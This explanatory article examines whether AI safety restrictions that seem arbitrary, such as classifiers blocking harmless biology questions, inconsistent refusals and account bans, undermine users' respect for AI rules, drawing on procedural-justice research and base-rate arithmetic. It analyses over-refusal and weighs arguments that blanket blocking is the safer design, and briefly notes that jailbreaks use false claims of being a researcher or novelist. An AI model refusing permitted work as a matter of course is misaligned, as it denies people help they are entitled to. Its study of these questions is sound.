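# Perceived arbitrariness of AI safety rules and its effect on legitimacy and compliance

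## AI restrictions and what makes them look arbitrary

Companies limit what their public AI systems will do. Most people expect a chatbot to refuse to help with a nerve agent, but they may be surprised when it refuses a homework question about snake venom, or answers the question on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday. They may well conclude that the restriction is arbitrary. Perceived arbitrariness is the belief, among people subject to a rule, that its application follows no reason they can see or accept. This belief can be mistaken, since a rule may have a good reason that users have not been told. Perceived arbitrariness matters for AI safety because people who lose patience with unreasonable restrictions might also stop respecting sound ones.

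### How a restriction reaches a user

AI restrictions usually begin as written rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars Claude users from designing weapons, writing malware, sending spam or handing in AI-assisted work without permission, among many other things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) set comparable terms for ChatGPT and the company's other services.

Developers around the world have also begun to publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. OpenAI describes its Model Spec this way in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Model Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example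 of each. The model should refuse to help anyone make a bomb. Its default is to avoid abuse, but it should generally agree to "roast" a user who asks for a comic insult.

Developers train a model to follow the written rules. Roughly, they give it example requests, reward the replies that fit the rules, and repeat this until the model tends to decline what it should. Declining all or part of a request is called a refusal. Training doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the model generates each reply anew and usually picks its words partly at random. The same request may therefore get different replies.

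Some products add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that flags requests or answers as risky. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how one is built. Staff write rules about which content is in scope, develop training data from those rules, train the classifier on the data, and check that it still catches harmful requests while letting more harmless ones pass. The classifier runs on every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it also checks whatever else the model reads, such as files, web search results and stored memories. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger it.

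What happens after a request is flagged depends on the product. Some requests are blocked outright. On Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, the usual result is a fallback, meaning that a less capable model handles the request. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, and flagged requests about hacking techniques go to the earlier Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any reply appears. Its stated reason is that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

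Penalties apply to the account instead of the single request. Anthropic may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI suspends accounts temporarily or closes them permanently, and its *Transparency and content moderation* lists the severity of a violation and the user's past record among the factors the company weighs. Both companies consider appeals. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Not all of those bans concerned dangerous requests, because Anthropic also bans accounts created from unsupported locations, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

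### Why the layers disagree

Usage policies depend on purpose and permission, which software can rarely detect. Anthropic, for example, permits security testing if the system's owner has authorised it. Yet its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists penetration testing, in which a security specialist tries to break into a system to find its weak points, among the requests that may trigger a fallback to another model. The classifier relies on the text of the request, which looks much the same with or without the owner's consent. Anthropic accordingly tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy.

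The same difficulty is more acute in biology. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about those components could come from a chemist, a student or a poisoner. Anthropic calls such material dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm and that the line between the two is often hard to draw.

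Training also creates mismatches, and OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind revisions of the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. It can accidentally instil behaviour that contradicts the text. It cannot cover every situation that arises when millions of people use a product. Finally, a model can learn to give the right replies for the wrong reasons, then respond wrongly to requests unlike those in its training. When OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

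Some blocking of harmless requests is deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that it would otherwise have to delay the model for weeks or months. The company describes a "safety margin" around the content it worries about, within which the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless. An update in August 2026 narrowed this margin and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing.

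A false positive is a harmless request that the system flags or blocks. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, counting a flag as false only when the content lies outside the scope the company has set. A vaccine researcher's question about virology lies inside that scope, so a classifier that blocks it is working as designed, even if the researcher is harmless. Company figures on false positives can therefore look better than the experience of people whose requests are flagged or blocked.

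Finally, companies don't revise all the layers at once. The biology update reached Anthropic's own apps in August, but the current usage policy took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. OpenAI also points out that its Spec covers only the model, not the rest of the product, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A user who has read the whole Spec therefore still cannot predict every block.

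### Overbreadth, inconsistency and lack of explanation

A rule can look arbitrary because it covers too much, because the people in charge apply it unevenly, or because they never explain it. These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Suppose a pool's managers want to keep weak swimmers out of the deep end, so they bar everyone under sixteen. This rule suffers from overbreadth, meaning it covers harmless cases, such as strong swimmers of fifteen, along with the harmful ones it targets. But the lifeguards enforce it on every child, and a sign explains that they have no time to test people one by one.

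Now suppose the managers use a reliable swimming test instead and explain it on the sign, but the lifeguard turns away some people who fail and lets others in. This is inconsistency, which means treating similar cases differently. The rule itself is well designed, and the reason for it is public.

The lifeguard might instead stop exactly those who failed the test, every time, but never say why. A girl who does not know that the test matters sees only that the lifeguard whistles at her and not at her brother. The only fault in this case is the lack of explanation.

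How arbitrary a rule looks depends on what the swimmers believe, so a rule can seem more or less arbitrary than its quality warrants. Parents who read the sign about under-sixteens may grumble but accept it. Swimmers may not notice the uneven lifeguard's inconsistency for months if they never compare experiences. The silent lifeguard, who enforces the best rule in the best way, could easily cause the most resentment.

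### The forms inconsistency takes

AI products look most plainly arbitrary when someone sends the same request twice and gets an answer the first time and a refusal the second. Researchers have measured how often this happens. AI products can also seem arbitrary when they respond differently to near-identical wordings. "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" and "Which cleaning products make a toxic gas when mixed?" call for the same fact, but a model might answer only the first, which sounds more cautious.

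AI companies can also treat users differently. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes stricter filters that the company may temporarily apply to people who repeatedly break its policies. Anthropic also factors "account trust signals" into its safeguards, but does not list them. Other users can face fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions to its usage policies case by case.

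Restrictions also differ between products. Anthropic has given Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, whereas Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions at all. A student who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may find that a toxicology question now sends her back to Opus 5. Restrictions on a single model can also vary by platform. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, the change came first to its own apps and platform, with the versions on Amazon, Google and Microsoft services to follow.

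Restrictions also change over time. In June 2026, during the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards, a journalist asked "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a weaker model, but soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Written rules change more slowly. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that developers could not use its models to build generators of tweets and Instagram posts, a rule that does not appear in its current policy.

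Restrictions can also be stricter for mild harms than for serious ones. The comparison is easy to make because the policies group very different things together. OpenAI lists real-money gambling with terrorism and weapons development, and Anthropic has universal prohibitions on both biological weapons and erotic chats. If a model refused to help a novelist with a love scene but helped someone else polish a plausible scam letter, the novelist would have reason to wonder what the strictness is for.

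Finally, rules can look arbitrary when they lack congruence, the match between a published rule and what the company enforces. The company may block a use that its policy allows, as with the authorised penetration tester, or allow one that it forbids. For example, a pupil who asks for an essay and hands it in as her own breaks the policy, but she will probably get the essay because her request looks the same as one from a pupil who wants a model answer to study.

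Many of these differences have reasons. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, and a user with a string of violations poses a greater risk than a new one. Whether two cases are alike depends on which facts count, and the company often has facts that the user does not, so a policy that seems inconsistent to the user may be consistent. These reasons do not justify a model both answering and refusing the same request within a minute, where chance alone can make the difference.

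### Legitimacy, compliance and spillover

In the study of law and authority, legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make rules and that people ought to obey it. Compliance is whether people follow a rule, regardless of what they think of it. A biologist may fully accept that Anthropic should guard against bioweapons and still reword her prompt until it gets past the classifier, while a colleague who thinks the safeguard is absurd may comply because evading it takes too long.

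Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, apart from the outcome. Notice, reasons and a chance to appeal all affect it. Anthropic gives users notice by labelling each fallback reply with the model that wrote it. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users, with details and reasons, when it acts against their accounts.

Spillover is the effect of one rule's bad reputation on whether people obey other, unrelated rules. A chemistry student who evades a filter because it keeps blocking her coursework is resisting only that rule. Spillover occurs if she also concludes from the filter that AI rules in general are nonsense, and so stops telling her university when she has used AI.

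A blocked request calls for no obedience, since the user simply does not get the answer. Compliance becomes an issue where people have a choice, and with AI it can mean several things:

- keeping to the usage policies, including the bans on jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its restrictions) and on opening a new account to get round a ban;
- stating one's purpose truthfully, whether in a prompt or in an application for wider access;
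- staying with a product that has safeguards when alternatives with weaker ones are available;
- following the AI rules of an employer or a school;
- supporting AI regulation, or at least not opposing it.

Some reactions on this list follow from a refusal much more directly than others. Someone whose harmless question is refused can easily reword it on the spot. Moving to another product takes more effort, and turning against regulation requires blaming governments for what a company's software did. Evidence that people reword their questions would not show that they turn against regulation.

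The central question is whether restrictions that look arbitrary make people less willing to accept AI safety rules in general, including the well-founded ones. Some think they do, because people obey authorities they regard as fair, and an authority that enforces foolish rules loses the respect its serious rules depend on. Others accept overbroad rules as necessary for safety. If one missed request could help somebody build a weapon, they consider it tolerable to annoy a great many users. Still others think user acceptance matters little, since a safeguard that works will stop a dangerous request whatever the user thinks of the rule.

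## The view that rules seen as unfair lose obedience

The view that arbitrary restrictions make people less likely to obey an authority rests mostly on research about courts and police. The best-known researcher in this field is the American psychologist Tom Tyler. His theory links obedience to how officials treat people, while the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley link it to what the rules forbid and punish. On both accounts, bad restrictions on AI could reduce compliance with good ones.

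### From fair treatment to obedience

Tyler set out his theory in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He thought punishment had some effect on obedience but explained too little of it, because most people obey most laws even though police can't watch everyone. His view differed from a popular explanation, which was that people obey out of self-interest when the likely punishment outweighs what they would gain by breaking the rule.

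His explanation starts with an encounter, such as a traffic stop or a court hearing. The person involved judges the fairness of the procedure by whether the officials listened, told the truth and seemed to be trying to be fair, and much less by who won. If the procedure seemed fair, the person sees the authority as more legitimate, and the sense of duty that comes with this leads people to obey even when they could get away with disobeying. In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of the book, Hamilton (1991) says the lesson for officials is that if they are "good guys", the citizens will be "good citizens".

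People also obey because they think the forbidden act is wrong. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler points out that this motive is missing for some laws, since many Americans see nothing immoral in copying software or ignoring parking rules. People can still obey these laws because they see the authority behind them as legitimate. AI usage policies are probably similar, because few people feel guilty about rewording a blocked prompt.

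The theory also offers an explanation of spillover. Legitimacy belongs to the authority, so it supports every rule the authority makes. Bowers and Robinson (2012) add in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* that legitimacy may even carry over from one institution to another. A driver who respects the police will probably move her car when an officer asks, even if she can't see why. But if officers humiliated her at an earlier roadside check, she may ignore the request, even though the check had nothing to do with parking.

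By the same reasoning, an authority with plenty of legitimacy can impose a few foolish rules without losing obedience. Hamilton describes a reserve of support that can carry officials through hard times, but doubts that it is unlimited, since people who are short of potatoes may not be satisfied with the freedom to complain about the shortage. Similarly, a courteous notice might not satisfy a biologist whose work a classifier interrupts every day.

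AI companies depend on voluntary obedience when users state their purpose, because software can rarely check whether they are telling the truth. If Tyler is right, users who think the company treats them fairly will be honest more often. But users may not regard an AI company as an authority. They can cancel a subscription, whereas people cannot choose their police. They may also see a refusal as a defect in the product rather than a rule they ought to obey.

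### The Chicago study

Tyler's main evidence was a panel study. In the spring of 1984, interviewers spoke by telephone with 1,575 randomly selected Chicago residents for about 25 minutes each. A year later they interviewed 804 of them again. To study the effects of actual encounters, Tyler used the 652 people in the first wave and the 291 in the second who had recently had more than superficial dealings with the police or courts. Nearly half of the 652 had called the police for help, about a third had been stopped by the police, and the rest had gone to court.

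In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler analysed the first wave to see whether people's satisfaction and their views of the authorities depended on getting what they wanted or on thinking the procedure and result were fair. On average, judgments of fairness explained 24% of the variation in people's reactions that favourable outcomes and treatment could not explain, while favourable outcomes and treatment explained only about 1% that judgments of fairness could not. A fair procedure mattered more than a fair result for views of the authorities, as opposed to satisfaction with the outcome.

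These findings concern opinions. To study behaviour, Tyler asked people how often they broke six minor laws and compared their answers with their views on legitimacy. *Integrating theories of law obedience* (Waubert de Puiseau, Glöckner and Towfigh, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.22, so differences in legitimacy could account for about 5% of the differences in compliance. When Tyler allowed for other influences, such as the perceived risk of getting caught, the effect of legitimacy shrank by 70%.

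Some of the effect remained, and the evidence that punishment deters lawbreaking is also mixed. Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues cite a review of 40 deterrence studies by Pratt and colleagues, in which the chance of detection correlated at -0.33 with lawbreaking, but the severity of punishment had almost no correlation with it. So legitimacy may still be worth having, particularly for rules that an authority can't easily enforce. But the Chicago figures are not evidence that an authority that loses some legitimacy will face mass disobedience.

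Hamilton praised the study because following people over time gives better evidence of cause and effect than a single survey, but warned that Tyler's causal models are "theories, not facts". Other models might fit the same data, and the panel results, which rest on the smallest samples, most need replication.

### What people count as fair

If obedience depends on fair procedure, AI companies need to know what people regard as fair. Tyler took most of his criteria from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who proposed six in 1980. All of them can be applied to an AI refusal:

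- Consistency means similar treatment of different people, and of the same person over time. The snake venom question that gets an answer on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday fails this test.
- Bias suppression keeps favouritism and prejudice out of the decision. A model would fail if it explained drug interactions to people who wrote like doctors but refused people who made spelling mistakes.
- Accuracy means that the decision is right on its merits. Fable 5 failed when it handed "What is protein?" to a weaker model.
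- Correctability means that people can challenge a wrong decision. Users can appeal against a ban, but after a single refusal they usually have to reword the request or give up.
- Representation gives the people affected a say. A pharmacist can tell a chatbot why she needs to know about overdoses, though this helps only if the system takes her explanation into account.
- Ethicality means that the process meets general standards of decency. Tyler measured it by asking whether officials were polite and showed concern for people's rights. A refusal that hinted that a worried parent was planning a poisoning would fail.

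A company could do better on some of these criteria just by rewriting its messages. It could apologise, avoid accusations and invite the user to explain, while its classifier kept blocking the same harmless questions. It would have to change what the classifier blocks to improve consistency.

The evidence on how much consistency counts is mixed. Tyler cites four earlier studies that identified it as the most important of Leventhal's criteria, but in Chicago it hardly mattered. Tyler put all the criteria into one statistical model to see how much each contributed to people's judgment that a procedure was fair. The officials' apparent effort to be fair had the largest weight, at 0.30, followed by honesty at 0.23 and ethicality at 0.21. Consistency had a weight of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

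Tyler found this puzzling and suggested that people lacked the information to compare their treatment with other people's. Someone who calls the police about a noisy neighbour learns little from a friend's speeding ticket. Prisoners know a good deal about how courts treat other defendants, and they use that knowledge to judge their own sentences. AI users are more like the prisoners, because they can send the same request twice within a minute or find a stranger's screenshot of the answer they didn't get. Consistency also mattered more to the Chicago residents whose encounters had ended badly, and a refusal is a bad outcome for the user.

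Tyler's measure may also have failed to capture inconsistency. He asked people whether they had fared better, worse or about the same compared with others, with their own past experiences and with what they had expected. Those answers reflect luck as much as consistency, and elsewhere in the same analysis Tyler used them to measure how favourable people's experiences were. A low weight for this measure is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind inconsistency.

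Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, asked about consistency more directly. They followed Australian nursing homes through two government inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart. Inspectors rated each home on 31 standards of care, and the researchers asked the directors what they thought of the inspectors. About half agreed that inspection teams were "pretty consistent", and roughly a third disagreed. When independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, their ratings matched almost perfectly. A fair number of directors therefore saw inconsistency in a system that had very little.

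Directors who thought the inspectors were consistent were more satisfied with the scheme (a correlation of 0.38), but compliance at their homes did not improve significantly more than at other homes. A combined score for procedural justice did not predict improvement either. Control, meaning the directors' sense that they could put their case and influence the ratings, was the only aspect of fair procedure that predicted improvement. Praise from inspectors was also associated with better compliance.

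Perceived inconsistency made nursing home directors unhappy but did not make their homes less compliant. This is the closest thing in this literature to a test of whether perceived inconsistency reduces compliance, and it counts against the idea. But Makkai and Braithwaite point out that the inspectors were unusually consistent and well regarded, so the study's findings may not hold where grievances are stronger. A nursing home also can't ignore its regulator as easily as a chatbot user can open another app.

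### The argument from moral credibility

Robinson and Darley (1997) argue in *The Utility of Desert* that people behave well mainly because of their consciences and the opinions of those around them. The criminal law can strengthen these influences, but only if people trust its judgment about what is wrong. They call this trust the law's moral credibility. The law gains it by punishing people roughly as the community thinks they deserve, and loses it when punishments depart from those views.

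In 1972 William Rummel took $120.75 from a Texas bar owner to buy a part for an air conditioner, and never came back. Because he had two earlier felony convictions for small frauds, he received a life sentence, which the US Supreme Court upheld. *The Disutility of Injustice* (Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig, 2010) uses the case to show how far punishments can depart from ordinary ideas of justice. People who hear of enough such cases may not take the law's next condemnation seriously, and Bowers and Robinson imagine them dismissing it as "wrong again".

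The argument is strongest where people can't judge the harm for themselves, as when conduct looks harmless but isn't. If the law has a good record of forbidding what is harmful, people may avoid such conduct without fully understanding why it is forbidden. A system of rules that condemns harmless acts loses this advantage, because people can no longer infer much about danger from a prohibition.

AI safety has many cases of this kind. A hobbyist may not know why a question about growing a particular microbe would worry a biosecurity specialist. A chatbot's refusal to answer could make her stop and consider the risk. But if the chatbot has already refused to discuss cleaning products and love scenes, she has little reason to think this refusal indicates a real danger, and she will probably look for the answer elsewhere.

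Tyler's theory and the moral credibility argument lead to different predictions when a company handles a bad rule well or a good rule badly. Suppose a chatbot refuses a harmless question about bleach, but politely explains why and offers an appeal. Tyler's theory predicts little damage, because the procedure was fair. Robinson and Darley would expect damage anyway, because the refusal was wrong. Now suppose the chatbot curtly refuses to help with a nerve agent. Tyler would worry about the manner, while Robinson and Darley would see a rule that matches what nearly everyone believes. Bowers and Robinson want the law to be both procedurally fair and morally credible, but they would put moral credibility first in the uncommon cases where it can't be both.

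The evidence for the moral credibility theory is disputed. Robinson and colleagues first compared popular crime-control measures, such as long mandatory sentences for repeat offenders, with ordinary people's views, and found the law much harsher. Their laboratory studies then suggested that a loss of moral credibility can make people less willing to cooperate with the law and defer to it, and they saw a similar pattern in existing national surveys. Janice Nadler's experiments had already linked unjust laws to a greater willingness to break unrelated ones. But *Putting Desert in Its Place*, a *Stanford Law Review* article, reports seven further studies and reaches conclusions that challenge the theory.

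Even if the theory holds for criminal law, it may not apply to chatbots. Unlike a conviction, a refusal usually doesn't signal to the community that someone has done wrong, and a company may openly say that it blocks many innocent requests to catch a few dangerous ones. Users who never took refusals as moral guidance can't lose trust in them as moral guidance. The argument applies better to users who treat refusals as warnings of danger, since they can learn that the warnings are unreliable.

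### What happened when police changed their manner

Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues tested whether fair treatment by police produces legitimacy in an experiment in Queensland, Australia, reported in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (2013). They randomly divided 60 roadside breath-testing operations into two groups of 30. In one group, officers carried out the usual test, which took less than half a minute and involved little conversation. In the other, officers followed a script that took about a minute and a half. They told drivers that the stop was random, spoke about deaths on the roads, asked for views on police priorities and thanked the drivers for their time.

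Drivers in both groups received a questionnaire to complete later. Those who had heard the script, which added about a minute of conversation, thought the encounter fairer and had a better opinion of the police in general. This supports the first link in Tyler's chain. But only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and it didn't measure whether they drove more safely afterwards.

The script also combined several things that matter separately for AI, and the trial can't show which of them worked. Only the remark about random selection dealt with arbitrariness, by assuring drivers that the officer had not singled them out. The rest was courtesy, explanation and a chance to speak. Because the police stopped drivers at random in both groups, the trial also can't show the effect of choosing them more or less consistently.

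Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland (*Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy during Road Traffic Encounters*, 2015). They paired 20 road policing units and randomly chose one from each pair to adopt the new approach during a Christmas road safety campaign. Questionnaires from 816 drivers showed no improvement in trust or legitimacy, and drivers' satisfaction with the officers who stopped them fell in the test areas relative to the others.

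MacQueen and Bradford later attributed part of this to how the police had introduced the scheme. Some officers misunderstood its purpose or resented it. Drivers may therefore not have been treated much more fairly than before, so the Scottish result doesn't prove that fair treatment is useless. It shows that instructions to be fair can fail in practice. Software will deliver a considerate message every time, but people may stop finding the same apology considerate after seeing it many times.

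In *Reforming the Police through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), David Weisburd and colleagues studied 120 crime hot spots (small areas with a lot of crime) in three American cities. Some of the officers patrolling them received 40 hours of training in procedural justice and others did not. Trained officers treated people more respectfully, gave them more opportunity to speak, and made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime in their hot spots fell by 14% relative to those with untrained officers.

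That is the best evidence so far that fairer policing can accompany less crime, though it fits Tyler's chain less neatly than it seems to. Residents of the hot spots with trained officers were less likely to think that police harassed people or used too much force, but they did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate or procedurally fair. If crime fell because people felt a greater duty to obey, the surveys should have shown some change in legitimacy. Perhaps the residents surveyed had rarely met the officers, or perhaps better policing reduced crime in some other way.

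### Correlation and cause

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected more generally in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that researchers had too readily taken correlations as proof that fair treatment causes obedience. They agreed that people who think the police are fair also tend to regard them as legitimate and to obey the law. A review of 64 studies listed in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018) also found that procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance were positively correlated on average, though the results varied a great deal.

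The link between perceived fairness and obedience has other possible explanations. Someone who grew up respecting authority may judge a traffic stop generously and also obey the law, with neither causing the other. Someone who often breaks the law may have more unpleasant encounters with the police and therefore complain of unfairness. Because most studies ask people how officers behaved, they can't easily separate actual treatment from the attitudes of the person describing it.

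A survey of AI users would have the same problem. People who dislike rules will probably resent refusals more than others do, and will also be more inclined to jailbreak the model. A researcher who asked about both would find that resentful users break more rules, even if the refusals had changed nobody's behaviour.

Tyler replied in *Procedural Justice and Policing* (2017) that the theory doesn't rest on police surveys alone, because experiments and research in other settings, such as courts and workplaces, lead to similar conclusions. This reasonably answers the charge that the whole theory rests on correlation. Laboratory experiments can show that fair procedures change people's reactions, and the Queensland trial showed it at the roadside. But Nagin and Telep's objection still applies to the final link, from legitimacy to obedience, where researchers have much less experimental evidence.

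Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues gave 84 people, mostly students, and 412 members of the German public six scenarios about minor offences, such as speeding, littering and travelling without a train ticket. People who saw the legal system as more legitimate reported less inclination to break the law, even after accounting for fines, the risk of detection and self-control. People were also more law-abiding than fines and the risk of detection alone would predict. This favours Tyler's view that people obey the law for reasons beyond avoiding punishment. The researchers randomly varied the risk of detection in some scenarios, but they could only measure people's existing beliefs about legitimacy, so some other characteristic of the people who held those beliefs may explain the link.

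### Appeals and errors in AI hiring

Tyler's theory implies that people value a fair procedure for its own sake, as a sign of respect. A more practical explanation is that they value it because it corrects mistakes. If users want appeals only because classifiers make errors, AI companies could reduce the need for appeals by improving their classifiers.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the two explanations in a conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each person compared eight pairs of hiring systems, whose features varied at random, and picked the system in each pair they would rather face. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in whether a human made the final decision, whether there was an independent check for bias, and whether applicants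 could appeal, ask for a human from the start or receive an explanation.

The option to appeal raised the chance that people would choose a system by about 16 percentage points, a meaningful explanation raised it by about 13, and human involvement raised it by 27. Human involvement had roughly as much effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which raised the chance by about 29 points.

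People valued appeals nearly the same whether the system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten or three in ten. The same was true of explanations, bias checks and the right to ask for a human, though human involvement may have become slightly less valuable at the highest error rate. If appeals mattered only as a way to correct errors, people should have valued them more in systems that made more errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that error correction can't fully explain the results, and that people may value procedure partly for itself.

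Respect is one possible reason, but the experiment doesn't establish it. As Wang and colleagues note, people may have doubted that an error-prone company would run a good appeals process, and so valued appeals less where they were most needed. The choices were also hypothetical, and the features cost nothing. A job seeker who wants to appeal a rejection might not bother to appeal a chatbot's refusal to explain a chemical reaction.

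The experiment also did not measure obedience, but its results suggest that people's behaviour can differ from their views of legitimacy. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted that it was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. People who need something from a system may put up with it even if they think it has no right to judge them.

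The descriptions of the systems did not include how consistent their errors were. A system that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants might reject the same people every time, perhaps because it penalizes gaps in a CV, or a different 20% each time, so that an applicant rejected on Monday could pass with the same form on Tuesday. The choices therefore can't show which kind of system people would find easier to accept.

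## The view that overbroad rules are the price of safety

Robinson and Darley argue that a rule that forbids harmless conduct damages the authority behind it. Defenders of such rules reply that any safeguard that stops dangerous users will also stop some innocent ones.

### What crude rules are good for

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave a general defence of crude rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule singles out one feature of a situation and ignores the others. A restaurant might ban dogs because dogs tend to annoy diners. The ban also keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and it doesn't cover other animals that would annoy diners, such as a bear. Schauer argued that any general rule can misfire in this way, because it relies on what is usually true.

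The restaurant could instead tell its waiters to turn away any animal likely to annoy people. Guide dogs could then come in, but waiters make mistakes too, and might misjudge a dog's temper or give in to a pushy owner. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. If the ban leads to six mistakes and the waiters make ten, the ban is better, even though turning away the guide dog was obviously silly.

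Crude rules also make decisions more predictable and leave less to the discretion of the people who apply them. Drivers know what a limit of 55 miles an hour requires. If a police officer's only instruction were to "ensure safe driving", she could stop almost anyone. Schauer thinks people often overstate the value of predictability, and he puts more weight on limiting discretion. An officer may believe that an unauthorised wiretap would do good in a particular case, but the rule against it means the decision isn't hers to make.

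This argument applies well to AI safeguards, because users can argue with a chatbot. A model that judges each request on its merits might answer more harmless questions about toxins, but it would also have to judge whether users are telling the truth about who they are and why they ask. Many jailbreaks rely on false claims of this kind, such as being a vaccine researcher or needing a recipe for a novel. A classifier that blocks the whole topic, whatever the user claims, is harder to get past by lying.

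Schauer thought that whether rules beat judgment depends on who is deciding and in what setting. He described American judges as following a rule unless they have an especially strong reason not to. In *Playing By the Rules*, a review of Schauer's book, DeCew (1994) expected many readers to remain unpersuaded, partly because they might not share Schauer's worry about judges making mistakes. The case for crude AI rules likewise depends on how often models and classifiers misjudge people, so it should weaken as they improve. It also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

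### Why most blocks hit innocent people

Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. Suppose also that its classifier catches 95 of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,999. The company then blocks 10,094 requests, about 99% of which come from innocent users, even though the classifier sorts about 99% of all requests correctly.

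This happens because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Computer security has long had the same problem. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins, and that an acceptable rate may sometimes be unattainable.

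The table shows variations on the example. The classifier catches 95% of malicious requests in every row. The last column gives the break-even point, which is how many times worse answering a malicious request must be than blocking a harmless one for blocking the flagged requests to be worthwhile.

| Malicious requests per million | Harmless requests flagged | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that hit innocent users | Break-even point |
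|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 99.1% | 105 times |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91.3% | 11 times |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 on average | 10,000 | 99.9% | 1,053 times |
| 100 | 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 97.6% | 40 times |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 84.0% | 5 times |

The two lowest error rates come from real systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and that a newer set flagged 0.05%. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with biology, so the error rate on biology questions is probably higher. Even at 0.05%, more than four in five blocks in the example affect innocent users.

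Other detectors show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined systems that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector ranked an attack above a harmless case about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks had made up 0.1% of cases, about 0.4% of its alerts would have been correct.

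The share of correct alerts also depended on the type of harmless case. When attacks made up 2% of cases, 11.7% of alerts were correct if the harmless cases were ordinary, but 3.9% were correct if the harmless cases were all hard for the detector to distinguish from attacks. Biology has many such cases because many of its questions are dual-use.

If 99 out of 100 blocked users are innocent, a refusal that hints at bad intentions will nearly always insult someone who has none.

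### When blocking is still worthwhile

Blocking a request can be right even if the user is probably innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains how to make decisions when one kind of mistake is worse than another. If blocking a harmless request does harm F, answering a malicious one does harm M, and correct decisions do no harm, the company should block a request when the chance that it is malicious exceeds F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. If answering a malicious request is a thousand times worse, the threshold is about 0.1%.

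Banks face the same choice with card payments. Refusing a genuine payment annoys a customer, while approving a fraudulent one can cost the bank the full amount. With Elkan's illustrative figures, a bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, even though most of the customers it refuses near that threshold will be honest.

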